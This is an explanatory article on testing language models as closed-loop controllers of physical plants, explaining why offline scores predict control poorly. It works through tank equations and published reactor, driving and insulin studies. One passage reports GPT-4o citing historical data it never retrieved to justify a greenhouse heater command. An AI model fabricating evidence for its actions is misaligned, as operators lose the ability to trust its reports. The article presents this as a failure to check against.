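# Testing language models as controllers of physical plants: why closed-loop behaviour differs from offline accuracy

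## How a language model is placed in a control loop

A control loop keeps a physical quantity near a chosen value by repeatedly measuring it and correcting it. Thermostats, cruise control and the thousands of loops in a chemical plant work this way, and a short formula usually computes the correction. In recent years researchers have tried using large language models for this step instead. These programs generate text one fragment at a time, and they can turn a temperature reading and an instruction in plain English into a heater setting. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) recounts an early case from 2023, in which GPT-4, with a few worked examples in its prompt, regulated building temperature as well as controllers that had learned by trial and error.

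When a language model controls a plant, each answer changes the temperature and therefore the next reading the model receives. An offline test gives the model recorded readings and compares its answers with those of a good controller. This test is easy to run, but it omits the feedback, which is a large part of the difficulty.

### The heated tank

In a simple control loop, an electric heater has to keep a tank of water at 60 °C. The tank is the **plant**, the physical process under control, and 60 °C is the **setpoint**. A thermometer in the water is the **sensor**. The **controller** compares the thermometer's reading with the setpoint and sends the heater a command. The heater is the **actuator**, the device that turns the command into a physical effect. Cold water running in or a draught across the tank wall also changes the temperature. Engineers call these uncommanded influences **disturbances**.

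The heater then changes the temperature, the thermometer measures the change, and the new reading goes back to the controller. This return path is **feedback**. A timer that runs the heater for ten minutes every hour has no feedback, so it would heat a tank near boiling as much as a cold one. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, lists the same parts and adds the signals that pass between them. Its definition also includes feedback, since a disturbance changes the process and the resulting sensor signals go back to the controller.

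PID control is the usual controller for a tank like this and the usual baseline for judging a language model. Its command is a weighted sum of the present deviation from the setpoint (the proportional term), the deviation accumulated over time (the integral term), and the rate at which the deviation is changing (the derivative term). The integral term keeps growing while any deviation remains, so it removes the permanent offset that the proportional term alone often leaves. The derivative term reduces the command before the temperature overshoots.

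### One cycle, from reading to command

A language model takes in and produces text, so ordinary software has to connect its input to a thermometer and its output to a heater. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026) describes its set-up in enough detail to follow a whole cycle. The plant is a 50 × 50 × 60 cm box with a heater and a fan, and each cycle lasts 60 seconds.

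The software begins each cycle by writing a prompt with updated values for the current temperature, the ambient temperature and the setpoint. The rest of the prompt is fixed. It states that the heater raises the temperature and accepts any value from 0 to 1, while the fan lowers it and accepts only 0 or 1. It also defines the error as the temperature minus the setpoint and instructs the model to use smaller control values when the error is small. This instruction describes proportional control but doesn't specify how strongly to respond to a given error, so the model has to choose that itself.

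The controller includes the prompt's fixed wording as well as the model, so a test result applies only to the combination tested. When Østensen and colleagues changed the wording to put low heater use ahead of accuracy, the average error of Mistral 7B, the middle-sized of their five models, rose from under 1 °C to 6.5 °C.

The model then generates its answer as tokens, which are short pieces of text. It writes a heater value of 0.35, for example, as a few characters in a row. It picks each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it, so two identical prompts can lead to different commands. Vyas and Mercangöz reduce this variation by setting the sampling parameters close to their most deterministic values, and cap each turn at 512 tokens to keep responses fast.

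A parser, a small piece of conventional code, then extracts the numbers. Østensen and colleagues force the answer into JSON, a standard text format with named fields, so that the parser finds the reasoning in one field and the heater and fan values in others. If the plan is invalid, the software returns it to the model and asks for another. These checks can catch a missing field or an out-of-range heater value such as 1.4, but they will pass a well-formed command that no data supports. In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) report such a case from a small physical greenhouse controlled by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The prompt asked for settings to raise the air temperature from 28.4 °C to 31.0 °C, using the database of an earlier experiment as a guide. The query for the relevant rows never ran, but the model still returned a heater value of 0.75 with the fan on,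 and its explanation cited historical data that it had not retrieved. Rasheed and colleagues recommend also checking that the evidence exists before sending any command.

Finally, the actuator receives the number and holds it until the next answer arrives, which control engineers call a zero-order hold. In the box, the hold lasts one 60-second step. A slower model makes it longer. In one test, GPT-4's individual actions were accurate but it controlled temperature poorly, which *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024) attributes to long holds. During the hold, the plant's state changes, the sensor produces a new reading, and the software writes the next prompt.

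A working system also needs a **fallback**, a command or controller that takes over when the model's answer is late, invalid or rejected. Vyas and Mercangöz used a two-heater laboratory kit and first simulated the effect of each heater setting the model proposed. A validator then either accepted the result or sent the model a list of the limits that the proposal would break. If the model used up its permitted attempts, control passed to a conservative policy or a human operator. With these safeguards, the model performed about as well as PID.

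The choice of model can determine whether control works, even with the same loop and prompt. Over roughly 360 minutes, Qwen-3 14B kept the temperature of Østensen and colleagues' box within an average of 0.086 °C of a changing setpoint. The two smallest models, Gemma-3 1B and Phi-4 Mini, left the fan on and the heater very low while the box was several degrees too cold.

### Three positions for the model

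In the cycle above, the model commands the actuators itself. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) sorts the literature by how close the model is to the plant, and this **direct** position is the closest of three. It also has the weakest guarantees, because nothing in how a language model is built ensures that its commands keep a plant stable.

In a **supervisory arrangement** the model sets targets or limits for a fast conventional controller, and that controller moves the actuators. Du and Chan write it as

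u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(t_k)), from time t_k until the model's next answer at t_{k+1}.

Here u is the command to the actuator, x is the state of the plant, and κ is the conventional control law that runs in the inner loop. θ is the setpoint, constraint, or PID controller weights that the model last supplied. The inner loop may respond every few milliseconds, while θ changes every few seconds or minutes. If a call to the model fails, the inner loop keeps using the old θ. The system can remain stable if the inner loop tolerates disturbances and the model's errors stay within bounds.

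Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, uses a language model to set targets for a simulated distillation column, which separates a mixture of two liquids. Every five minutes, the model receives the column's compositions, its flow settings, the feed conditions and the error so far. It returns a target composition for the top product, another for the bottom product, and a reason. Plain code checks that the targets are physically possible and in the right order. If the code rejects a proposal, the model has two chances to revise it. If both revisions fail, the software repeats the last accepted targets, or aborts the run if there are none. A rate limiter smooths the change in targets, and the conventional control layer moves the column toward them.

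A supervisor can still do harm when it acts through an inner controller, because a conventional controller follows a badly chosen target just as it follows a good one. Rosenthal compared the supervised column with linear model predictive control, a standard industrial method that plans its moves on a linear model of the plant. Supervision cut the accumulated error to about a third or less, in the most favourable conditions, when the column had to reach new targets away from its normal operating point, but multiplied the error by about ten when the column had to be held steady against disturbances.

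The third position is **design beforehand**. The model proposes the weights of a PID controller or writes the control code, and its work ends before the plant starts. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys this kind of assistance, and *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (2026) benchmarks it. Du and Chan rate its guarantees as the strongest of the three, because engineers can verify the finished controller by classical methods before connecting it to the plant.

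The discussion below covers only the direct and supervisory positions, where the model keeps producing outputs while the plant runs and its earlier outputs affect the readings it receives later. If a model only designs the controller, it does not run in the loop, and engineers can test that controller like any other.

### A running example

The tank reduces to a plant that one can work out by hand. Let x be the deviation from the setpoint in degrees, so that x = 1 means the water is one degree too warm. One step lasts ten seconds. The command u is the temperature change that a heater setting produces over the step, counted from the setting that just holds the water steady: u = −0.5 means less heat than that, enough less to cool the water by half a degree. The plant is then

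x(next) = x + u.

When u = 0, the deviation does not change. x has the same sign as the error in the prompt used by Østensen and colleagues. Many textbooks instead subtract the reading from the setpoint, which reverses the sign of the control rule but does not change the behaviour.

The expert rule, which serves as the model answer in later comparisons, is

u = −0.5x.

The rule removes half of the deviation at every step. The factor 0.5 is the **gain**, a measure of how strongly the command responds to a deviation. Substituting the rule into the plant equation gives x(next) = x − 0.5x = 0.5x. The first five steps from x = 1 are as follows.

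| Step | Time of reading (s) | Reading x | Command u | Next reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.125 | −0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.0625 | −0.03125 | 0.03125 |

After 50 seconds, about 3% of the deviation remains. The rule u = −x would have removed all of it in the first step, but only because this tank is ideal, with an exact sensor, no disturbances, and commands that take full effect before the next reading. A gain of 0.5 tolerates some departure from these conditions.

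### Three kinds of test

Suppose a language model replaces the expert rule and outputs −0.4 instead of −0.5 at x = 1. There are three ways to score it.

An **offline test** gives the model a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers, and no answer affects a later prompt. Here the prompts could be the five readings in the table, with the expert's commands as the answer key. The model's first answer is off by 0.1, but the second prompt still contains x = 0.5 because that reading comes from the record.

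An **outcome test** runs one model command in a simulator and scores the physical result, without prompting the model again. For example, the command −0.4 takes the tank from 1 to 0.6, and the score depends on how near 0.6 is to the setpoint, not on whether the command matches the expert's.

In a **closed-loop test**, the model's commands drive the plant or a simulator of it, and the new readings form the next prompt. After the model answers −0.4, the second prompt contains x = 0.6, a reading that is not in the table. The answer to that prompt produces the third reading, and so on. A **run** is one such test, from a starting state to a fixed end or a failure.

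Papers also use "closed-loop" for outcome tests, which can lead readers to overestimate a result. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model of 360 million parameters to move the control rods of a simulated nuclear reactor. In a test they call offline, they measured the average distance between the model's six rod parameters and the labelled ones. They also ran 2,000 simulations they call "closed-loop" for each version of the model. Each simulation starts the reactor from fixed rod positions, injects a single command, runs the physics to a set time and compares the final power with the target. The best version came within 1% of the target in 92% of cases. Lee and colleagues say the task has a single step, and the result is strong evidence for a single step. But the model never received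 a reading that its own command had produced, so the result doesn't show whether it would correct a miss or make it worse.

Østensen and colleagues also use the term "closed-loop control". In their work, each 60-second step brings a new temperature that depends on the earlier heater and fan values, and this continues for about 360 steps. Readers can easily tell the two uses of the term apart from a paper's methods section by counting the prompts in one simulation and checking where the numbers in the second prompt come from.

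## What a score on recorded prompts measures and how well it predicts control

An offline test needs only a log of past operation and a reference answer for each entry, without a plant or simulator. A tester can score thousands of answers in an afternoon, so this is a natural first test for a language-model controller. A few studies report both offline and control scores for the same models, and the evidence is mixed on whether a good offline score predicts good control.

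### The procedure

The tester first chooses states from the log. For the tank, these are temperature readings and anything else the prompt contains, such as the setpoint. Software inserts each state into the same fixed wording that the controller would receive in operation. The reference answer for each prompt can be the command that the logged controller or a human operator gave at that moment, or one that the tester computes afterwards from a trusted rule such as u = −0.5x. The model answers each prompt, the parser extracts the command, and the tester compares it with the reference.

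Two scores are common. **Exact match** is the share of answers that equal the reference. It suits commands with few possible values, such as a fan that is on or off. For a continuous command such as a heater setting, testers use the **mean absolute error**, the average distance between answer and reference:

MAE = (|u₁ − r₁| + |u₂ − r₂| + … + |u_N − r_N|) / N

Here u is the model's command, r is the reference answer and N is the number of prompts. Answers that the parser rejects have to count as failures, or a model that gives valid answers only to the easy prompts will get a misleadingly good average. Each prompt should also be sent several times, because a model can give different commands for the same prompt.

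The choice of states affects the score even more. A well-run plant spends most of its time near the setpoint, where the right command is to keep the current setting. If nine readings in ten are like this, a model that always returns the steady heater setting will match about nine reference commands in ten, although it cannot control anything. Driving research has had the same problem. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *iPad* that about 75% of the scenarios in the popular nuScenes dataset are trivial straight driving, and that AD-MLP, a method that uses no camera images, does exceptionally well there. In closed-loop simulation, AD-MLP completed none of 220 routes successfully.

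### Two assumptions behind the score

Offline scoring treats the reference as the only good answer, but in the tank example other answers can also be good. The table shows how three control rules compare on the five recorded readings from the expert's run, and how each performs when it controls the ideal tank for five steps from x = 1.

| Rule | Mean absolute error on the five prompts | Deviation left after five steps |
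|---|---|---|
| u = −0.5x (the expert) | 0 | 0.03 |
| u = −0.1x | 0.155 | 0.59 |
| u = −x | 0.194 | 0 |

The offline score ranks the sluggish rule above the one that removes the whole deviation at once. It measures only how much each rule differs from the expert.

The other assumption is that the logged states are the same states the model will encounter. A model that responds differently from the expert will bring the tank to temperatures that are not in the log.

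When the two assumptions fail, they bias the offline score in opposite directions. The score can be too low when several answers are good, and too high when the model's own commands lead it into unfamiliar states. A tester therefore cannot correct the score simply by lowering it.

### A reactor model that kept missing the reference answers

The small model that Lee and colleagues trained to control a simulated reactor is a clear example of the first failure. The reactor has two groups of control rods, called banks, and moving a bank changes the reactor's power. Each bank can be set from 0 to 180 steps, and every simulation starts with bank 1 fully withdrawn at 180 and bank 2 at 100. The model takes the starting power and the target power and outputs six numbers: a position, a time and a speed for each bank.

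Lee and colleagues used the simulator to generate training examples. Only bank 1 moves in 30% of them, only bank 2 moves in another 30%, both move at once in 30%, and they move one after the other in 10%. The model first learned what valid rod commands look like from examples with the power figures removed, and then learned which commands go with which change in power. They repeated this training with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples and tested each version in two ways.

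The table sets the offline error, measured on labelled examples held back from training, beside the results of the 2,000 simulations per version.

| Training examples | Position error, bank 1 moving alone (steps) | Position error, bank 2 moving alone (steps) | Power within 5% of target | Power within 1% of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.3 | 10.8 | 36.9% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 27.4 | 6.6 | 83.9% | 26.2% |
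| 100,000 | 27.0 | 6.7 | 97.4% | 92.0% |

The last two columns are outcome-test results, since each simulation carries out only one command.

The flat 27-step error covers only commands that move bank 1 alone, while the best version moved only bank 2 in about 76% of its simulations. It is fairer to compare error and success within one type of command. When the model moved bank 1 alone, it succeeded less than half the time after 1,000 examples, in 419 of 452 attempts after 10,000, and practically always after 100,000. The offline rod error for these commands did not improve at all. The smallest offline test had only 27 such cases, so the difference between 26.3 and 27.4 is meaningless. For commands that move bank 2 alone, the offline error fell between the first two versions as success rose. It then stayed level while success rose further, from 1,231 of 1,425 attempts to practically all of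 them.

Many different rod commands produce the same power, because the command has six numbers and the result only one, so a change in one number can make up for a change in another. The label is whichever of these commands the data generator produced. In an invented example, two positions 54 steps apart both give the target power and are equally common as labels. A model that always returns one of them matches the label half the time and is 54 steps off the other half, for a mean absolute error of 27 steps. A model that always returns the midpoint has the same mean absolute error, even though the midpoint may give the wrong power.

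The success rates also need a baseline, and the simulator's single-command format limits the options. Lee and colleagues used a proportional rule that converts the desired change in power into one rod movement. With a single gain, it came within 5% of the target in 40.7% of simulations. This rose to 75.8% with six gains, one each for small, medium and large increases and decreases. They label both versions PID, but neither has an integral or derivative term or can correct a miss as a real PID loop would. The six-gain rule succeeded every time in four of its six ranges. Most of its failures were in large power reductions, where it succeeded in only 16.9% of cases because the rods it relied on had little effect left when deeply inserted. The language model's lead over this rule therefore comes largely from large power reductions. A version of the language model that skipped the first phase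 of training succeeded in 0.3% of simulations.

### Driving methods with both kinds of score

The reactor study compares an offline score with an outcome test. The best evidence about closed-loop control comes from driving, where many research groups publish results on two benchmarks. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected these results in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* and compared the rankings. The ranked methods are neural networks that plan a path mainly from camera images, and most have no language component.

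The closed-loop benchmark is Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

The oldest offline score in this field is path error, the average distance between the planned path and the one that the expert driver took. The newer NAVSIM benchmark works differently. It takes a recorded moment from real traffic, asks for a plan covering the next four seconds, and simulates the car following that plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The score is

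NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, a crash cannot be offset by a smooth ride. Researchers usually class NAVSIM as open-loop or offline, but it carries out one plan and scores the physical result. In the terms used here that is an outcome test.

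Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when two scores rank the methods in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed and near 0 when they are unrelated. Because lower path error is better, ρ would be −1 if path error were a perfect predictor. They report −0.36 across seven methods, which is not statistically significant. Recomputing ρ from the values in their table gives about −0.14, an even weaker correlation. Guo and colleagues list path error and driving score for eleven methods and variants, which give a ρ of about −0.26, also not significant.

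Two variants in that list, TCP and TCP-traj, had the same path error of 1.70 but driving scores of 40.7 and 59.9. Path error was still informative at the extreme, since AD-MLP had by far the largest error, 3.64, and the lowest driving score.

The NAVSIM score predicted driving ability much better than path error did, with ρ = 0.90 across eight methods. The two results are not strictly comparable, because they use different sets of methods and different versions of the driving score. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both sets. The NAVSIM score ranks these three correctly by driving ability, while path error ranks them in reverse order.

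### How far to trust a correlation from eight methods

The table lists the eight methods in order of their NAVSIM score. It also includes a ninth, iPad, which Guo and colleagues tested on both benchmarks.

| Method | NAVSIM score | Progress part (EP) | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
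| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| iPad | 91.7 | 88.0 | 65.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

Adding iPad lowers the correlation from 0.90 to about 0.83. A shift this large from one method is normal for a sample of this size. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.90 from eight pairs has a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 0.98. The driving scores are also noisy. Wang and colleagues put the variation between repeated evaluations of one model at about 5 points, and most of the published values come from a single evaluation. Two of the seven gaps between neighbouring methods in the original ranking are smaller than 5 points.

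The correlation also depends on which published scores are used. Guo and colleagues list VADv2 at 80.9 on NAVSIM, in a different configuration from the one that scored 89.3. Using the lower score would cut the correlation to about 0.60, so Wang and colleagues were right to look for matching configurations. Even matched scores may not come from one trained controller. Guo and colleagues trained iPad once on NAVSIM's recordings of real roads and again on Bench2Drive's simulated ones, so its two scores come from the same design with different learned weights.

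SafeDrive shows the most instructive reversal, ranking third of the eight on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. It has the best results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance. Wang and colleagues conclude that it drives too cautiously and loses points for slowness, but their data fit this explanation poorly. SafeDrive makes more progress offline than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, both of which do better in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues also say that the version of the driving score in this comparison leaves out the penalty for low speed, which is reported separately. iPad shows the same reversal, yet it drove well above the average speed of the traffic around it. The cause of these reversals has not been established.

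The parts of the NAVSIM score differ in predictive value. Progress alone gives ρ = 0.83, and collision avoidance alone gives 0.45. All eight methods score between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, which hardly separates them, so the low correlation doesn't show that collisions matter less. Four of the simpler formulas that Wang and colleagues tried gave the same 0.90 as the full one, but eight methods are too few to show which formula is best.

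The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gives four structural reasons why offline and closed-loop scores disagree. Two are the failed assumptions described above. Third, recorded traffic does not react, so when a car cuts in front of another in a replay, the other car does not brake suddenly. Fourth, closed-loop results depend on the simulator and on the software that turns a plan into steering and throttle. Guan and colleagues accept safety-aware scores as evidence about closed-loop driving but not as a substitute for testing it, and they warn that the correlations depend on the sample.

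### Language models that answer questions about traffic

The methods in the NAVSIM comparison differ considerably from a general language model that receives a prompt and writes a command. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) is a closer match. This benchmark tested 15 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Thirteen were general-purpose and two were specialised for driving.

The offline part consists of 14,000 questions about recorded traffic scenes. Perception questions concern a single moment, such as the distance to the nearest object. Memory questions require the model to combine several camera views or moments, for instance to count vehicles without counting any twice. Reasoning questions are about what another road user will do next, or the order of a set of images. In the closed-loop part, each model drove through 100 simulated scenarios by producing low-level control signals.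 The score is the product of route completion, safety and efficiency.

The rank correlations with closed-loop driving were 0.66 for perception, 0.60 for memory and 0.42 for reasoning. With 15 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.52 to be significant at the 5% level, so the result for reasoning is compatible with no relation. The overall offline average has a rank correlation of about 0.63 with closed-loop driving.

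Models that score better offline tend to drive better, but the relationship is too weak to use for choosing between two candidates. ReasonDrive, a specialised model, ranked 12th offline and 4th in driving, while Gemma-3 12B ranked 6th offline and 11th in driving. DA-DriveLM, the other specialised model, was the best of all 15 at identifying the state of objects in a scene but drove the worst.

All the models drove badly. The best averaged 12.6, although it reached 43.9 in one family of scenarios, and nine of the 15 averaged below 1.3. Much of the closed-loop ranking therefore orders models that almost completely failed, and the correlations might differ among models that can drive.

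*DriveHierarchy* also reports an experiment that changes one model and tracks both its offline and driving scores, which is closer to what a developer does. The base model, Qwen3-VL 8B, had a driving score of 0.90. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, covered the offline tasks where the model lagged furthest behind the best models, but not driving itself.

| Fine-tuned on | Change in offline average | Driving score afterwards |
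|---|---|---|
| Distance and locating objects | +2.1 | 4.9 |
| Counting across views and relative position | +0.4 | 5.2 |
| Predicting other road users | +7.1 | 4.6 |
| All of these | +20.9 | 8.0 |

Training on offline weaknesses improved driving, and the version with the largest offline gain also had the largest driving gain. Among the three partial versions, however, the one with the smallest offline gain drove best. All three drove about equally well, so some of the benefit may come from fine-tuning of any kind. The experiment did not include a version fine-tuned on unrelated material, which would have settled this.

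### Accurate forecasts and the wrong response to insulin

The offline answers discussed so far have been commands, plans or descriptions of a scene, but a controller may also rely on forecasts. For example, a model may predict the effects of several possible commands and pick the best. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) tested whether an accurate forecaster is a safe basis for such choices, using blood glucose control in type 1 diabetes. Here an insulin pump takes the place of the heater. It lowers glucose by delivering a steady background flow of insulin and larger single doses.

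The study compared seven trained forecasters, none of them a language model. On records from four clinical trials, their typical error in predicting glucose one hour ahead was between 22 and 35 mg/dL, depending on the forecaster and the trial. In every trial, all seven did better than assuming that glucose would not change.

Namazi and Shakeri then tested whether the forecasters could predict the effect of changing a patient's insulin. Patients cannot live through the same afternoon twice with different doses, so the researchers used a simulator of the human body and trained the forecasters afresh on its data. Each test compared two simulations with the same patient, history and meals but different insulin plans. When the background flow of insulin changed, six of the seven forecasters got the direction of the effect right in only 4.7% to 9.5% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing.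 These six had wrongly learned that more insulin raises glucose. The seventh could not respond to insulin at all because of its design.

The gap was large for one of the six, a simple statistical model called ARIMAX. Its four-hour glucose forecasts were off by about 27 mg/dL on simulations where the usual controller set the insulin, but its error in predicting the effect of a change in the background insulin flow was 141 mg/dL.

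The cause is probably in the logs, which come from an automatic controller that gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising. In these logs, more insulin is therefore followed by higher glucose (a correlation of 0.45 for the background flow). When the experimenters varied the flow themselves, the correlation was −0.93.

The same trap exists in the tank. In the expert's run every command is u = −0.5x and every next reading is 0.5x. Three different formulas therefore fit the log without any error:

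- x(next) = x + u, which is correct
- x(next) = 0.5x, in which the heater has no effect
- x(next) = −u, in which more heat makes the water colder.

No amount of data from this controller can separate them, because the controller always follows its rule. Separating them requires data in which the command changes independently of the temperature.

Predictions for single doses were better. ARIMAX predicted the direction correctly in 85.7% of cases, and the other five forecasters that respond to insulin did so in 48% to 76%. But when choosing among 14 possible doses, ARIMAX picked the best one in only 6.25% of cases, and the most successful forecaster did so in 31.25%. Always using one fixed option, chosen with hindsight, would have been best in 47.5% of cases.

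Namazi and Shakeri measured clinical accuracy and insulin responses on separately trained versions of the forecasters, and did not connect any of them to a complete controller. Their measure of the best dose covers only four hours, so it may favour large doses that cause harm later. The wrong direction of the insulin response does not depend on that measure, and a controller that relied on that response would add insulin when glucose was already low.

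### Using an offline score as a screen

A screen selects which candidates to test in closed loop. It can pass some poor controllers, because the closed-loop test will expose them. Rejecting a good controller is a worse mistake, because nobody will look at it again.

By that standard, the safest offline checks need no reference answer. The tester can immediately reject a controller that gives invalid commands, exceeds the actuator's limits or responds in the wrong direction. To check the direction, the tester sends pairs of prompts that differ only in one reading, such as 58 °C and 62 °C with a setpoint of 60 °C, and confirms that the colder tank gets more heat. Such a check could have exposed the two small models that left the fan on in a box several degrees too cold. If the model forecasts the effects of commands, the pairs should differ in the command instead. The correct answers then have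 to come from a simulator or an experiment, because an ordinary log can give the wrong sign for a command's effect.

For ranking the remaining candidates, scores based on consequences have the best support, from both the reactor and the driving results. They need a simulator, and anyone who has one could run a closed-loop test directly, but an outcome test calls the model only once per case. A single six-hour run of the heated box took about 360 calls, so 2,000 outcome cases need about as many calls as six runs.

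Distance from a reference answer is a much weaker predictor of control. It can rule out gross outliers such as AD-MLP, and it is a reasonable measure where only one command is acceptable, but small differences in distance should not be used to choose between models. Scores on questions about the plant help identify what a model lacks, but the correlations in *DriveHierarchy* are too low to justify excluding a candidate because of those scores.

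How strict a screen can be depends on the plant and the controllers, so each tester has to calibrate it. In the driving data, for example, if the minimum for further work is a driving score of 70, a NAVSIM cut-off of 88.5 keeps all four of the original eight methods that reach it and rejects three that fall short. It also keeps SafeDrive, which falls short, and would keep iPad if that were added. This is a good screen, but the best rejected method scored 88.3 on NAVSIM and the lowest score among the successful ones was 88.6. That margin is far too thin to rely on, so a careful tester would set the cut-off lower and accept a few more closed-loop tests.

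To do the same for a language-model controller, the tester collects serious candidates that differ in model, prompt or worked examples. Adding clearly poor variants would raise the correlation without making the offline score better at separating the serious ones. The offline prompts and scoring formula have to stay fixed from this point, because trying many formulas on a few variants will turn up one that seems to fit. The tester then runs each variant in closed loop several times from the same set of starting states. The spread between repeated runs of one variant shows which differences between variants are real.

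The tester then plots the variants' offline scores against their closed-loop scores and sets the cut-off slightly below the lowest offline score of any variant that controlled well. The tester checks this cut-off on a few variants left out of this step. Eight variants are enough to reveal a useless offline score, but too few to show that a score predicts control well. With 30 variants, a correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.80 to 0.95.

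Such variants usually have much in common, which helps. Wang and colleagues cite work by the driving company Waymo in which offline error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve within one family of models, but not across families. Even within a family, the relation may not be reliable. All three versions of the reactor model belonged to one family, and the rod error still did not reflect most of the improvement. A calibration also becomes outdated. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating it as new paired results arrive, and for a language-model controller, a new model version or a reworded prompt is reason enough to run a few variants through both tests again.

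## How feedback amplifies or absorbs the model's errors

The gain mainly determines whether a model's error fades, persists or grows in a closed loop, as one equation shows for the tank.

### The equation of the loop

The tank follows x(next) = x + u. Suppose the model responds to a deviation with gain k and also makes an error e, which may differ from step to step:

u = −kx + e

Substituting this into the plant equation gives

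x(next) = x − kx + e = px + e, where p = 1 − k.

Each step multiplies the existing deviation by p and adds the newest error. With the expert's gain of 0.5, p is also 0.5, so an eighth of any error remains three steps after it first affects the temperature. The loop is **stable** when |p| is below 1, because old deviations then fade. For this tank, that requires a gain between 0 and 2.

| Gain k | Factor p | Effect on a deviation |
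|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Above 1 | Grows on the same side of the setpoint |
| 0 | 1 | Stays, and all later errors add to it |
| Between 0 and 1 | Between 0 and 1 | Shrinks without crossing the setpoint |
| 1 | 0 | Disappears in one step |
| Between 1 and 2 | Between −1 and 0 | Changes sides at every step but shrinks |
| 2 | −1 | Changes sides for ever at the same size |
| Above 2 | Below −1 | Changes sides and grows |

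These ranges assume that each command takes full effect before the next reading; delay makes the stable range narrower.

A stable loop also limits the damage from continuing errors. If no error is larger than E, then after n steps from a starting deviation x₀

|x_n| ≤ |p|ⁿ|x₀| + E(1 + |p| + |p|² + … + |p|ⁿ⁻¹).

The first term shrinks to zero and the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − |p|), so the remaining deviation is at most E/(1 − |p|). This bound is 2E for a gain of 0.5. It is 10E both for a gain of 0.1, which corrects too slowly, and for a gain of 1.9, which overshoots by almost as much as the original deviation.

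Du and Chan apply the same reasoning to a supervisory arrangement, where the remaining deviation grows with the bound E on the model's errors and with the time between calls. They offer this as a design template, not a theorem, and assume only that large errors are improbable, so a language model may have no fixed E. In the tank, with a gain of 0.5, a single error of 5 degrees shrinks below 0.2 degrees within five further steps, but the first peak may already have exceeded a temperature limit.

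### Three controllers with the same offline error

Take a log in which the average size of the deviation, the mean |x|, is 0.1. Three controllers each have a mean absolute error of 0.2 against the expert on this log:

- u = −0.5x + 0.2, which has the expert's gain and a constant bias
- u = −0.5x ± 0.2, which has the expert's gain and an error whose sign is random at every step
- u = −2.5x, which has no bias or randomness but five times the expert's gain. It differs from the expert by 2|x|, and this averages 0.2.

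They behave very differently in closed loop, starting from x = 0.1. For the random controller, the table shows the standard deviation over many runs.

| Step | Constant bias: deviation | Random error: standard deviation | Gain of 2.5: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.23 | −0.76 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 5.77 |

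The biased controller settles where its correction cancels its bias, at 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which is the worst case the bound allows. An integral term would remove the offset, but a language model can imitate one only if the prompt contains past readings or the accumulated deviation. The prompt for Østensen and colleagues' heated box gives only the present temperatures and the setpoint, so a constant bias there would persist.

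Random errors partly cancel. The variance V of the deviation settles where V = p²V + 0.2², which gives V = 0.053 and a standard deviation of about 0.23. In the long run the deviation is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, so its average size is 0.2, half that of the biased controller. Averaging four answers to every prompt would halve this spread but leave a bias unchanged. Less random sampling would not remove a bias either, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a reading is biased at that reading.

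The third controller multiplies the deviation by −1.5 at every step. After 100 seconds, a tank that started a tenth of a degree from its setpoint is almost six degrees away.

Trained controllers can show the same gap between offline error and closed-loop behaviour. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to imitate an expert that controls a simulated two-legged walker. Between consecutive training updates, the offline error barely changed, but performance over 1,000 steps of walking fluctuated widely. The researchers attribute the fluctuations to tiny differences between versions of the network, which the feedback loop amplifies.

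### Disagreeing with the expert can help

The rule u = −x has a gain of 1 and therefore a p of 0. It disagrees with the expert at every deviation, but it removes the deviation in the ideal tank in one step. Command errors also have less effect under this rule than under the expert's. The bound falls from 2E to E, and a constant bias of 0.2 leaves an offset of 0.2 instead of 0.4.

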